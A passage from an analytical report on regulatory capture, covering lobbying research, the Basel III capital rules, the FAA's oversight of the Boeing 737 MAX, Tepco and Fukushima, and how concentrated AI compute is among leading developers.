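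Economists also disagree about whether the effect is harmful. In a later version of their paper, Huneeus and Kim calculated that eliminating lobbying would make the American economy 6 per cent more productive. Choi (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation*, showed that the answer depends on which firms taxes and rules burden most before any lobbying. If those are the most productive firms, lobbying can raise productivity by easing their burden. Choi estimated that American productivity would be 4 to 7 per cent lower without lobbying, according to *Lobbying, Trade, and Endogenous Misallocation*, Malkov's 2021 conference discussion of Choi's work.

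Market power and lobbying can strengthen each other. Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya (2022) built a model of this feedback loop that combines competition, innovation and policymaking over time. In their model, a dominant firm's political influence brings it protection from challengers, which preserves its dominance. Cowgill and colleagues summarise the result as a policymaker who "manages competition" to protect the dominant firm, and a market that ends up with less competition and innovation.

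A feedback loop between profit and political favours can level off before it produces a monopoly. Suppose a favour adds four percentage points to a firm's market share, and the firm uses the extra profit to win another favour worth two points, then one worth one point, and so on. Its total gain approaches eight points. If each favour led to another just as large, the firm would eventually take over the market. Cowgill and colleagues estimated one half of this loop, and Huneeus and Kim estimated the other, but neither team measured the strength of the whole loop.

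### Lobbying alone or together

Bombardini and Trebbi (2008), in *Competition and Political Organization*, found that firms in concentrated industries did more of their lobbying alone than firms in competitive industries, which relied more on trade associations. They studied American lobbying on trade policy from 1999 to 2001, matching almost 3,500 companies and trade associations to their industries and calculating how much of each industry's lobbying its firms did individually. Their finding is the opposite of what Olson's argument suggests, which is that firms in a concentrated industry should find it easiest to act together.

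A tariff can protect a single product, so a company that makes something with no close substitute can lobby for one alone, raise its price and keep its customers. If its domestic rivals make nearly the same thing, customers will switch to them if it raises its price, so it gains only when the tariff covers the whole industry. Bombardini and Trebbi estimate that the share of lobbying that firms did alone was 18 to 28 percentage points higher where products were hardest to substitute.

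The two economists compared industries with each other over a short period, so some other difference between the industries might explain the pattern. The pattern also doesn't contradict the merger results, because an industry's trade association can spend more after a merger even if its members increase their own lobbying faster.

Bombardini and Trebbi also found, in a 2009 working paper, that industries that lobbied mainly through an association obtained more tariff protection than those whose firms lobbied alone. They did not establish why. If the pattern holds elsewhere, concentrated industries might spend more on lobbying but use a less effective method.

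Safety rules may differ from tariffs because most apply to every firm in an industry. Bombardini and Trebbi cite survey evidence that firms lobby together mostly over general laws. A few dominant firms might therefore lobby together against a safety rule even if they would lobby separately for tariffs. They would have more reason to act alone if the regulator could grant waivers to individual companies.

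### Comments on proposed rules

American agencies must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. Researchers can compare the two versions to see whose requests the agency granted. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on AI rules, reviews this research. Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, including a 2006 article on business comments she wrote with Jason Webb Yackee, found that agencies responded to comments and that businesses had more influence than other groups.

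Businesses may simply have supplied better information. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Such comments cost money to prepare, so a system that rewards good evidence will also tend to favor those who can afford to produce it.

Love, who studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found less influence than the number of citations might suggest. Agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time they cited a comment. They often cited comments they were rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups. According to Tran and colleagues, Love explains that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy.

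A company with many citations may therefore be likely to sue rather than successful at lobbying. But Love's figure does not show that business loses two-thirds of the time. An agency can cite ten minor objections without acting on them and then grant the one request worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It may also have softened the rule before publishing the draft, in which case industry already has what it wanted and the comments change nothing.

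This work compares businesses with other groups, and none of it directly compares concentrated industries with those made up of many small firms. Cowgill and colleagues leave the link between lobbying and the resulting regulation to future research, and suggest studying one industry at a time.

### The Basel III endgame

American banking offers an unusually clear sequence of proposals for such a study. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, regulators from many countries negotiated stricter requirements for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors do. In 2017 they agreed on the last part, which American bankers call the Basel III endgame.

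In July 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed rules to carry it out. The plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by as much as 20 per cent, according to *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The Fed's board was split. By November 2023, the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another of the agencies, had acknowledged concerns in the comments about how the plan treated mortgages and traded securities, according to the news service Regulatory Report.

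The banks' campaign relied on the argument that higher capital requirements would make credit more expensive. A bank that needs more capital has to fund more of its lending with shareholders' money, which usually costs more than borrowing. Suppose a bank must have $100 billion of capital and the requirement rises by 20 per cent. If shareholders expect a return of 10 per cent and lenders accept 5 per cent, replacing $20 billion of debt with shareholders' money costs the bank an extra $1 billion a year. It may pass some of that on to borrowers. However, part of the $1 billion is not a cost to society, because companies can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, so the bank pays the government more tax.

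On 10 September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 9 per cent. Regulatory Report wrote that the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said he supported the changes and had been involved in them. The agencies never formally proposed this version. On 19 March 2026 they issued a new package, which *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, called a second full attempt. It would reduce large banks' requirements by about 5 per cent.

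| Stage | Change in large banks' required capital (per cent) | Result for a bank that needed $100 billion ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal, July 2023 | Up to +20 | Up to 120 |
| Outline of a revision, September 2024 | About +9 | About 109 |
| New proposal, March 2026 | About −5 | About 95 |

The percentages are rough and may not cover exactly the same banks, but the direction is clear. Coalition Greenwich, a consultancy that advises the industry, called the 2026 plan a "fundamental reversal in regulatory philosophy" in *Lower capital requirements set to unleash bank market-making*.

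The rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told a House committee that she expected to complete them soon. Portfolio reported that she meant before the end of the year. It also listed the changes banks still wanted, including one to the treatment of unused credit lines. The draft requires capital against 10 per cent of any unused line that a bank can cancel at will, such as the unspent part of a credit-card limit. Banks currently need no capital for these lines, and they warn that the requirement could make them lend less. Regulators reply that banks might not cancel the lines in a crisis.

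An unused credit limit of $10,000 would count as a loan of $1,000. If the bank needed capital equal to 10 per cent of the loan, it would need $100, which on the earlier assumptions would cost it $5 a year. This might be enough to make banks close some unused cards, but it would hardly end credit-card lending.

### Capture or correction

The banks lobbied hard, and the plan moved about 25 percentage points in their favour. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would still have to show that the lobbying helped cause the change and that the change harmed the public.

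The 2023 proposal cannot be used to measure the public interest, because it was a draft and may have been too strict. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) presents the new plan as an overdue improvement. Judging whether the 2023 proposal was too strict would require comparing the cost of extra capital with the value of making a crisis less likely. If the extra capital cost the economy $5 billion a year and a banking crisis cost $5 trillion, the requirement would cover its cost if it reduced the annual chance of a crisis by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Nobody can observe a change that small, so people can disagree about it in good faith for a long time.

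The causes are also hard to separate. Debevoise (2026), another law firm, wrote that the new proposals followed "significant backlash", but they also followed a presidential election and a change of leadership at the Fed. Bowman had voted against the 2023 plan. Barr announced the first 11 points of the retreat before the election, so the political changes cannot explain them. Criticism from the banks and others probably contributed to those 11 points, though it may have persuaded officials as well as pressured them. The other 14 points came after the change of government, and the banks' campaign may have mattered much less to them.

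So the case does not meet the standard for capture, but there is also not enough evidence to call it a justified correction. Good arguments against a 20 per cent increase, such as a mistake in the treatment of mortgages, support a smaller increase or none. To justify a cut, the agencies would also need to show that the old requirements were too high.

According to Coalition Greenwich, the largest banks built up significant extra capital while they expected the stricter 2023 rule to take effect. It never did, but researchers could still test the banks' warnings about cost by checking whether those banks lent less or charged more than similar banks that had not built up extra capital. This would be a fairer test than either side's forecasts.

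It would also help to know why each detail changed. The revision would look like a correction if officials mostly accepted the requests backed by good data and refused the others, while capture would be more likely if they accepted whatever the largest banks wanted most. Several of the banks' requests remain unmet, and their executives and lawyers no longer expect major changes to the final text, Portfolio reported.

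Smaller banks are getting relief too, which makes the case weaker evidence that concentration brings political success. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* lists a December 2025 proposal for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Those that choose simplified rules would need capital equal to 8 per cent of their assets instead of 9 per cent. This cut of about 11 per cent is proportionally larger than the one planned for the largest banks, though the two requirements work differently. Small banks have political advantages of their own, since almost every member of Congress represents some of them. But the simplest explanation for both cuts is that the government wanted lower capital requirements in general.

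## How aviation and nuclear regulators came to defer to the firms they oversaw

Statistics can link lobbying to results, but rarely show what happened between a firm and its regulator. Accident inquiries sometimes do, because investigators can obtain internal emails and question the people who wrote them. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Legislative inquiries into both disasters blamed regulatory capture. They found strong evidence that regulators had deferred to the firms, but not always in the decisions that led to the disasters.

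### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. It lacks the staff to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has assigned some of the work to private engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturers. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed these engineers itself and dealt with them regularly.

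In 2005 the FAA created a programme that delegated certification work to whole companies. Boeing could then choose and manage its own "authorised representatives", who acted for the FAA but whom Boeing paid. Company managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between these representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. Each engineer therefore had more than 60 representatives to oversee, in addition to certification work.

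The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, or 32 per cent. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. The tasks it delegated between those dates included reviewing safety documents for the software that later figured in both crashes.

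Delegation has a respectable record. Regulators in other countries use it too, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year. But most of the aircraft those airlines flew had been approved before the company-wide programme was fully running in 2009, so the record is better evidence about the older arrangement.

In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

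### What simulator training would have cost

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from a new Airbus model and promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. Simulator sessions are expensive, and few airlines had a simulator for the MAX. The FAA eventually approved a computer course that took about two hours.

Boeing had a large financial stake in whether the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. In December 2011 it had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA did so. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on this contract, and at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option. Airlines normally bear most of the cost of training their pilots, but the contract shifted part of it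 to Boeing, which also supplied the FAA with its information about the aircraft.

The training goal also affected the design. In 2013 Boeing's managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The company's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote in March 2017 that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulators. He also talked at least one airline out of using them.

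Boeing cited cost more openly in its argument about the MAX's warning system. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a system that ranks alerts for the pilots, but the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Aviation rules allow such exceptions when a company updates an old design and the cost is out of proportion to the safety gain, so the FAA's acceptance was not in itself improper. The House committee thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

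### What the FAA did not know about the software

The MAX's larger engines affected how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 189 people on the first and all 157 on the second.

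Boeing had evidence of the danger by 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, though Boeing had no legal duty to do so.

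In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system because, according to their minutes, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but according to the same minutes, the name was to be used only internally.

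In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a change that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not learn about the change until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the change and the request.

The FAA was partly at fault, because its own test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful but did not tell the offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing. But the approval of MCAS is mainly a case of information capture, and perhaps of deception, because officials could not defer to Boeing about a danger they did not know existed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one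 of them the following year.

### When managers overruled the FAA's engineers

Disputes unrelated to MCAS provide clearer evidence of deference. One concerned the cable that moves the MAX's rudder. If an engine broke apart, fragments could cut the cable. In 1989, engine fragments cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10 and left its pilots almost unable to steer. Safety rules require designers to minimise this danger. In 2016 FAA managers proposed to let Boeing show compliance without changing the design, and at least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree.

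A panel of FAA engineers and managers reviewed the dispute and concluded in January 2017 that the proposal did not meet the minimum level of safety. The manager with the final say replied that the agency had followed all its rules and procedures, and the FAA approved the aircraft in March. By the committee's count, at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, had recommended otherwise.

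Another dispute involved the 787 Dreamliner, whose wings contained copper foil to protect the fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing stopped using the foil and built about 40 sets of wings without it before getting the FAA's approval. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Building the wings first had made a refusal more expensive, because Boeing would have had to scrap or repair them.

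The committee found that managers in the rudder case had overruled engineers without a substantive rebuttal, although managers are entitled to overrule engineers, who may be too cautious. The best evidence that the FAA deferred to Boeing comes from the disputes over the rudder cable and the copper foil. Neither part played any role in the crashes, so this evidence does not explain why the FAA approved MCAS.

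The FAA's conduct between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes suggests that its deference to Boeing may have contributed to deaths. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It did not ground the MAX until three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. It said it had lacked the data to act sooner. Grounding the aircraft would also have disrupted airlines and their passengers, which gave Boeing some structural power whether or not it asked for help.

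### Error, money or capture at the FAA

The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, calls the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee were critical too, finding that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. These tests took place after both crashes, as part of returning the MAX to service.

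Other officials put more weight on honest error. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the final audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to the news site AVweb. Even Boeing's chief project engineer, who helped approve the more powerful version of MCAS, told House investigators that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

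Lack of money also explains much of the FAA's deference. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, 50 more would have cost the agency $10 million, as much as Boeing would have owed Southwest on ten aircraft. But the industry also influenced how thinly the FAA spread its staff. In 2012 Congress told the agency to work with industry on certification. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by Ali Bahrami, one of its managers, and a Boeing employee who worked on delegation. The committee's recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation further. Three unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017 that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own compliance correctly.

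In the rudder dispute, the FAA's own specialists did the work and managers set it aside, so neither error nor a lack of resources explains what happened. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff replied, though, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

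By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence that Boeing captured the FAA is fairly strong on intent, since Boeing's own records describe its efforts to avoid closer scrutiny, but weaker on cause. Investigators can show that Boeing kept information from the FAA and that FAA managers favoured Boeing on other matters, but they cannot show that a less deferential agency with the same information would have stopped MCAS.

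### Tokyo Electric's tsunami estimates

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood on Japan's Pacific coast, and the ground around its four oldest reactors was about 10 metres above sea level. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the plant kept much of its emergency electrical equipment in basements. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami flooded the site. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

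The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco), had revised its estimate of the largest likely tsunami several times.

| Year | Height at the plant (metres) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | 3.1 | The wave from Chile's 1960 earthquake |
| 2002 | 5.7 | A method published by Japanese civil engineers |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 | A government earthquake forecast |
| 2009 | 6.1 | The civil engineers' method with newer data |
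| 2011 | Up to about 15 | The actual tsunami |

The 2008 figure came from a trial calculation. In 2002 a government panel had warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. The panel put the chance of one within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any one stretch. Tepco's engineers assumed such an earthquake off Fukushima and found that water could reach 15.7 metres.

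In July 2008 Tepco's deputy head of nuclear power, Sakae Muto, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast before the company built anything. His staff had told him that a sea wall might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Many seismologists disagreed about the forecast, so there was some reason for a study. But Tepco added no temporary protection while it waited, and the study was unfinished when the tsunami came.

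By a rough calculation, even slight confidence in the forecast would have justified the expense. Suppose the wall cost 50 billion yen and would have prevented an accident costing 20 trillion yen, which is less than the government's later estimate. It would have been worth building if it reduced the chance of that accident by at least 0.25 percentage points. Even if the 6 per cent risk had only a one-in-20 chance of being real, the overall risk would have been 0.3 per cent. However, nobody at Tepco knew in 2008 what an accident would cost, and the calculation assumes that the wall would have worked.

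### What the nuclear regulator knew

Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the accident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In July 2012 it concluded that the relationship between Tepco and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, amounted to regulatory capture, which it described as a state in which "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases" (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 2012).

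Tepco did not tell the agency about the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. But the commission found that both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2009 Tepco also told the agency about a separate estimate of roughly 8 to 9 metres, based on a tsunami in the year 869. That was below the reactor buildings but well above the seaside pumps that cooled them. The agency did not order any protective work.

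The agency was similarly relaxed about earthquakes. After Japan tightened its seismic guidelines in 2006, the agency let utilities reinforce their plants at their own pace. The commission found that Tepco had done none of the required reinforcement on the three reactors that later melted down. It said Tepco and the agency had "deliberately postponed" decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

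The agency also relied on the industry for its methods. Utilities had paid for the research behind the civil engineers' method for estimating tsunamis, and many members of the society's tsunami committee worked for power companies or their research institute. When an official checked Tepco's estimate against the accepted standard, both had therefore come from the industry.

The commission concluded that Tepco opposed new rules mainly because they might interrupt the running of its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. If the agency required stronger protection, opponents of nuclear power could argue that existing reactors were unsafe. The cost of new equipment, such as a sea wall, was a smaller part of Tepco's motive. In October 2012 Tepco's own reform team admitted that the company could have done more, and that it had feared having to shut plants down until the work was finished.

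### Japanese accounts that disagree

The government's inquiry, known as ICANPS, also criticised Tepco and the regulator, but it put more emphasis on overconfidence. In its view, both had come to believe that an accident beyond their assumptions would not happen. It considered forming a team to examine the law on nuclear regulation, but decided that its three existing teams covered the subject well enough. The two inquiries agree on many of the failures, but differ on whether officials gave way to the industry or shared its overconfidence.

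Japanese courts have been more sympathetic to the people involved. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe evacuees compensation. The majority reasoned that if officials had ordered protection based on Tepco's estimate, the company would probably have built a sea wall, and the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction, would have flooded the site anyway. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight doors and similar measures could have protected the electrical equipment.

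In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former Tepco executives on charges of professional negligence. Three months later, the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, finding that the forecast had not been reliable enough to make them act urgently. Whether particular people broke the law is a narrower question than whether an agency served the public. The news site Rappler reported that the parliamentary commission traced the root causes to "organisational and regulatory systems" rather than any individual's competence. But the 2022 ruling weakens the claim that deference caused the accident, because a stricter agency might have ordered the wrong protection.

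### Jobs on the other side

Officials may go easy on firms that could later employ them. Ali Bahrami left the FAA in 2013 for the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group whose members include Boeing, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. Japan's industry ministry found that 68 of its former officials had taken senior or advisory jobs at power companies over 50 years. These careers show close ties between regulators and industry, but they don't show that anyone made a decision in return for a job.

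Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked for such an effect among American patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners decide many similar applications, so researchers can compare how each one treats different firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally approves 60 applications out of 100 would approve about 68 to 71 from a future employer.

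Patent examiners extended much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and they were most lenient in years when firms were recruiting. The extra patents also received fewer citations, a common sign of lower quality. These results make it less likely that examiners simply join firms whose applications are good.

The prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively than those who did not. Lawyers can show their skill by pursuing tough cases, whereas patent examiners have few ways to impress a future employer by rejecting applications. In aircraft certification the effect could go either way, because a manufacturer may want to hire an engineer who knows the rules well or a manager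 who is easy to deal with.

### Shared outlook and the duty to promote

Officials may also side with an industry without expecting anything in return. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they identify with, consider of higher status or know socially. He called the result cultural capture. It is most likely when the technical evidence is unclear, because officials then rely more on people they trust.

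Both cases contain hints of cultural capture. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy weapons to a knife fight, which suggests a difference in status as well as in numbers. In Japan, officials and engineers shared a belief that the country's reactors were safe, and the government inquiry similarly found overconfidence. But cultural capture is hard to prove, because an official who agrees with engineers out of friendship behaves just like one who agrees because they are right. The FAA managers' failure to answer their specialists' objections is better evidence, since managers who had weighed the arguments should have been able to explain their decision.

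A regulator that must also promote its industry has a more visible conflict of interest. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry responsible for expanding nuclear power, so closing reactors would have obstructed the ministry's policy. The FAA had a similar double role until 1996, when Congress removed the promotion of aviation from its mission after a fatal crash in Florida. FAA managers still sided with Boeing 20 years later, so separating safety from promotion is not enough to prevent deference.

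### What changed afterwards

Congress rewrote the rules on aircraft certification in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command, and the FAA must approve each authorised representative. The law also forbids managers to interfere with representatives' work. These provisions address the main failures over MCAS, although delegation continues. Two months later, the inspector general concluded that "much work remains", as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

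Congress soon relaxed one of the new requirements. The 2020 law required any airliner certified more than two years later to have a modern system for ranking alerts. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX, and its chief executive said the company might cancel one of them. In December 2022 Congress exempted both, but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. There was some safety argument for the exemption, because it kept the controls the same in every version, but it also suggests that Boeing's cost arguments still influenced Congress after 346 deaths.

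In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. American accident investigators concluded in June 2025 that Boeing's poor training and supervision had caused it and that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. The FAA had by then limited production of the MAX and taken back the final safety sign-off on individual aircraft. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing give that sign-off in alternate weeks. The same month it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging among other things that an employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to certify on its behalf for three years in 2025, and that authority remains in force in 2026.

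Japan went further and abolished its nuclear safety agency. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced it in September 2012, with legal independence from the industry ministry and limits on staff moving back to bodies that promote nuclear power. Its standards, which took effect in 2013, also apply to existing reactors. In November 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. In January 2026 Tepco restarted a reactor for the first time since the Fukushima accident, at a different plant.

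The new authority still depends on company data. In January 2026, Chubu Electric Power disclosed that it might have chosen its figures improperly when calculating the strongest earthquake its Hamaoka plant should withstand. The authority had already largely accepted the company's calculation, and it discovered the problem only because of a tip-off. It then suspended its review of the plant.

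## How much AI compute a few developers hold and what mandatory testing would cost them

According to the newest figures, a few companies own most of the world's AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. However, the leading developers probably use less than half of it, and two of the best known own almost none. If a few developers did control most AI compute, they would seem to be in a similar position to Boeing and Tepco, large companies that their customers could not quickly replace.

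### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates that Google alone held about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent.

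On these shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 1,150 to 1,600, depending on how the other 36 percentage points are split among Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. American competition authorities would consider a market in that range moderately concentrated, although they normally look at shares of sales rather than equipment.

Epoch AI measures compute in "H100-equivalents", dividing the number of simple calculations a chip can perform each second at its peak by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance depends on the job, and the choice of measure can matter a lot. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown nearly twice as much as its compute measured in H100-equivalents. A company with mostly new chips may therefore hold more useful capacity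 than its share of H100-equivalents suggests.

The ownership figures are also estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip makers' revenue and allocates the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' reports and news stories, then uses simulations to test how far errors in these inputs could change the result. China's share excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8 per cent but probably not change the five American companies' share much, because the world total already includes chips that smugglers bought from someone else.

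### Who uses them

Cloud companies rent out much of their chip capacity, so the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and includes the companies that own most of the chips.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
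| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take weeks or months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used roughly 38 to 51 per cent of working compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a similar, tentative estimate of probably under half for all five and 10 to 15 per cent for OpenAI. The rest goes to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements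 people see.

The leading developers' share of AI compute is probably growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's total and kept expanding a third faster than the world, they would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. Epoch AI offers this calculation as an illustration, since it assumes that chip factories and cloud companies could keep up. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The distinction between companies that own compute and those that rent it may also fade. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, wrote in November that the AI laboratories were "becoming hyperscalers", the industry's name for the largest cloud companies.

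For now, whether a company owns or rents its chips affects whether it has a reason to oppose a testing law. A law that delayed a new Anthropic model would cost Anthropic sales, while Amazon would probably still collect rent for the chips. Some companies that rent chips to Anthropic, including Google and SpaceX, also compete with it and might even gain if its model arrived late. SpaceX agreed in 2026 to let Anthropic use an entire data centre in Memphis and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

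### How AI compares with formula, aircraft and nuclear power

No AI developer has a position in computing like Abbott's in infant formula, where one plant made roughly 16 per cent of the American supply. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026. That would have been about 7 per cent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and is a smaller share of today's total.

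Sales of AI models are probably more concentrated than computing power. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But a business that wants an advanced AI model can still choose among at least five well-funded American developers, while airlines that want a large new jet have little choice beyond Boeing and Airbus.

Competing with the leading AI developers has become very expensive. Matching Anthropic's spending on compute would take a newcomer about 90 times as much money as it would have in 2023. The newcomer could rent compute rather than build a data centre, but it would have to bid against existing developers for scarce chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer would cost $200 billion by 2030 if trends continued. The four largest cloud companies may invest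 $1.8 trillion through 2028, according to an analyst cited in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026).

Open-weight models make it much easier for a company to enter the market a little behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. In cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October. Aviation and nuclear power have no equivalent, because a new company in those industries cannot download a recent product and start operating it.

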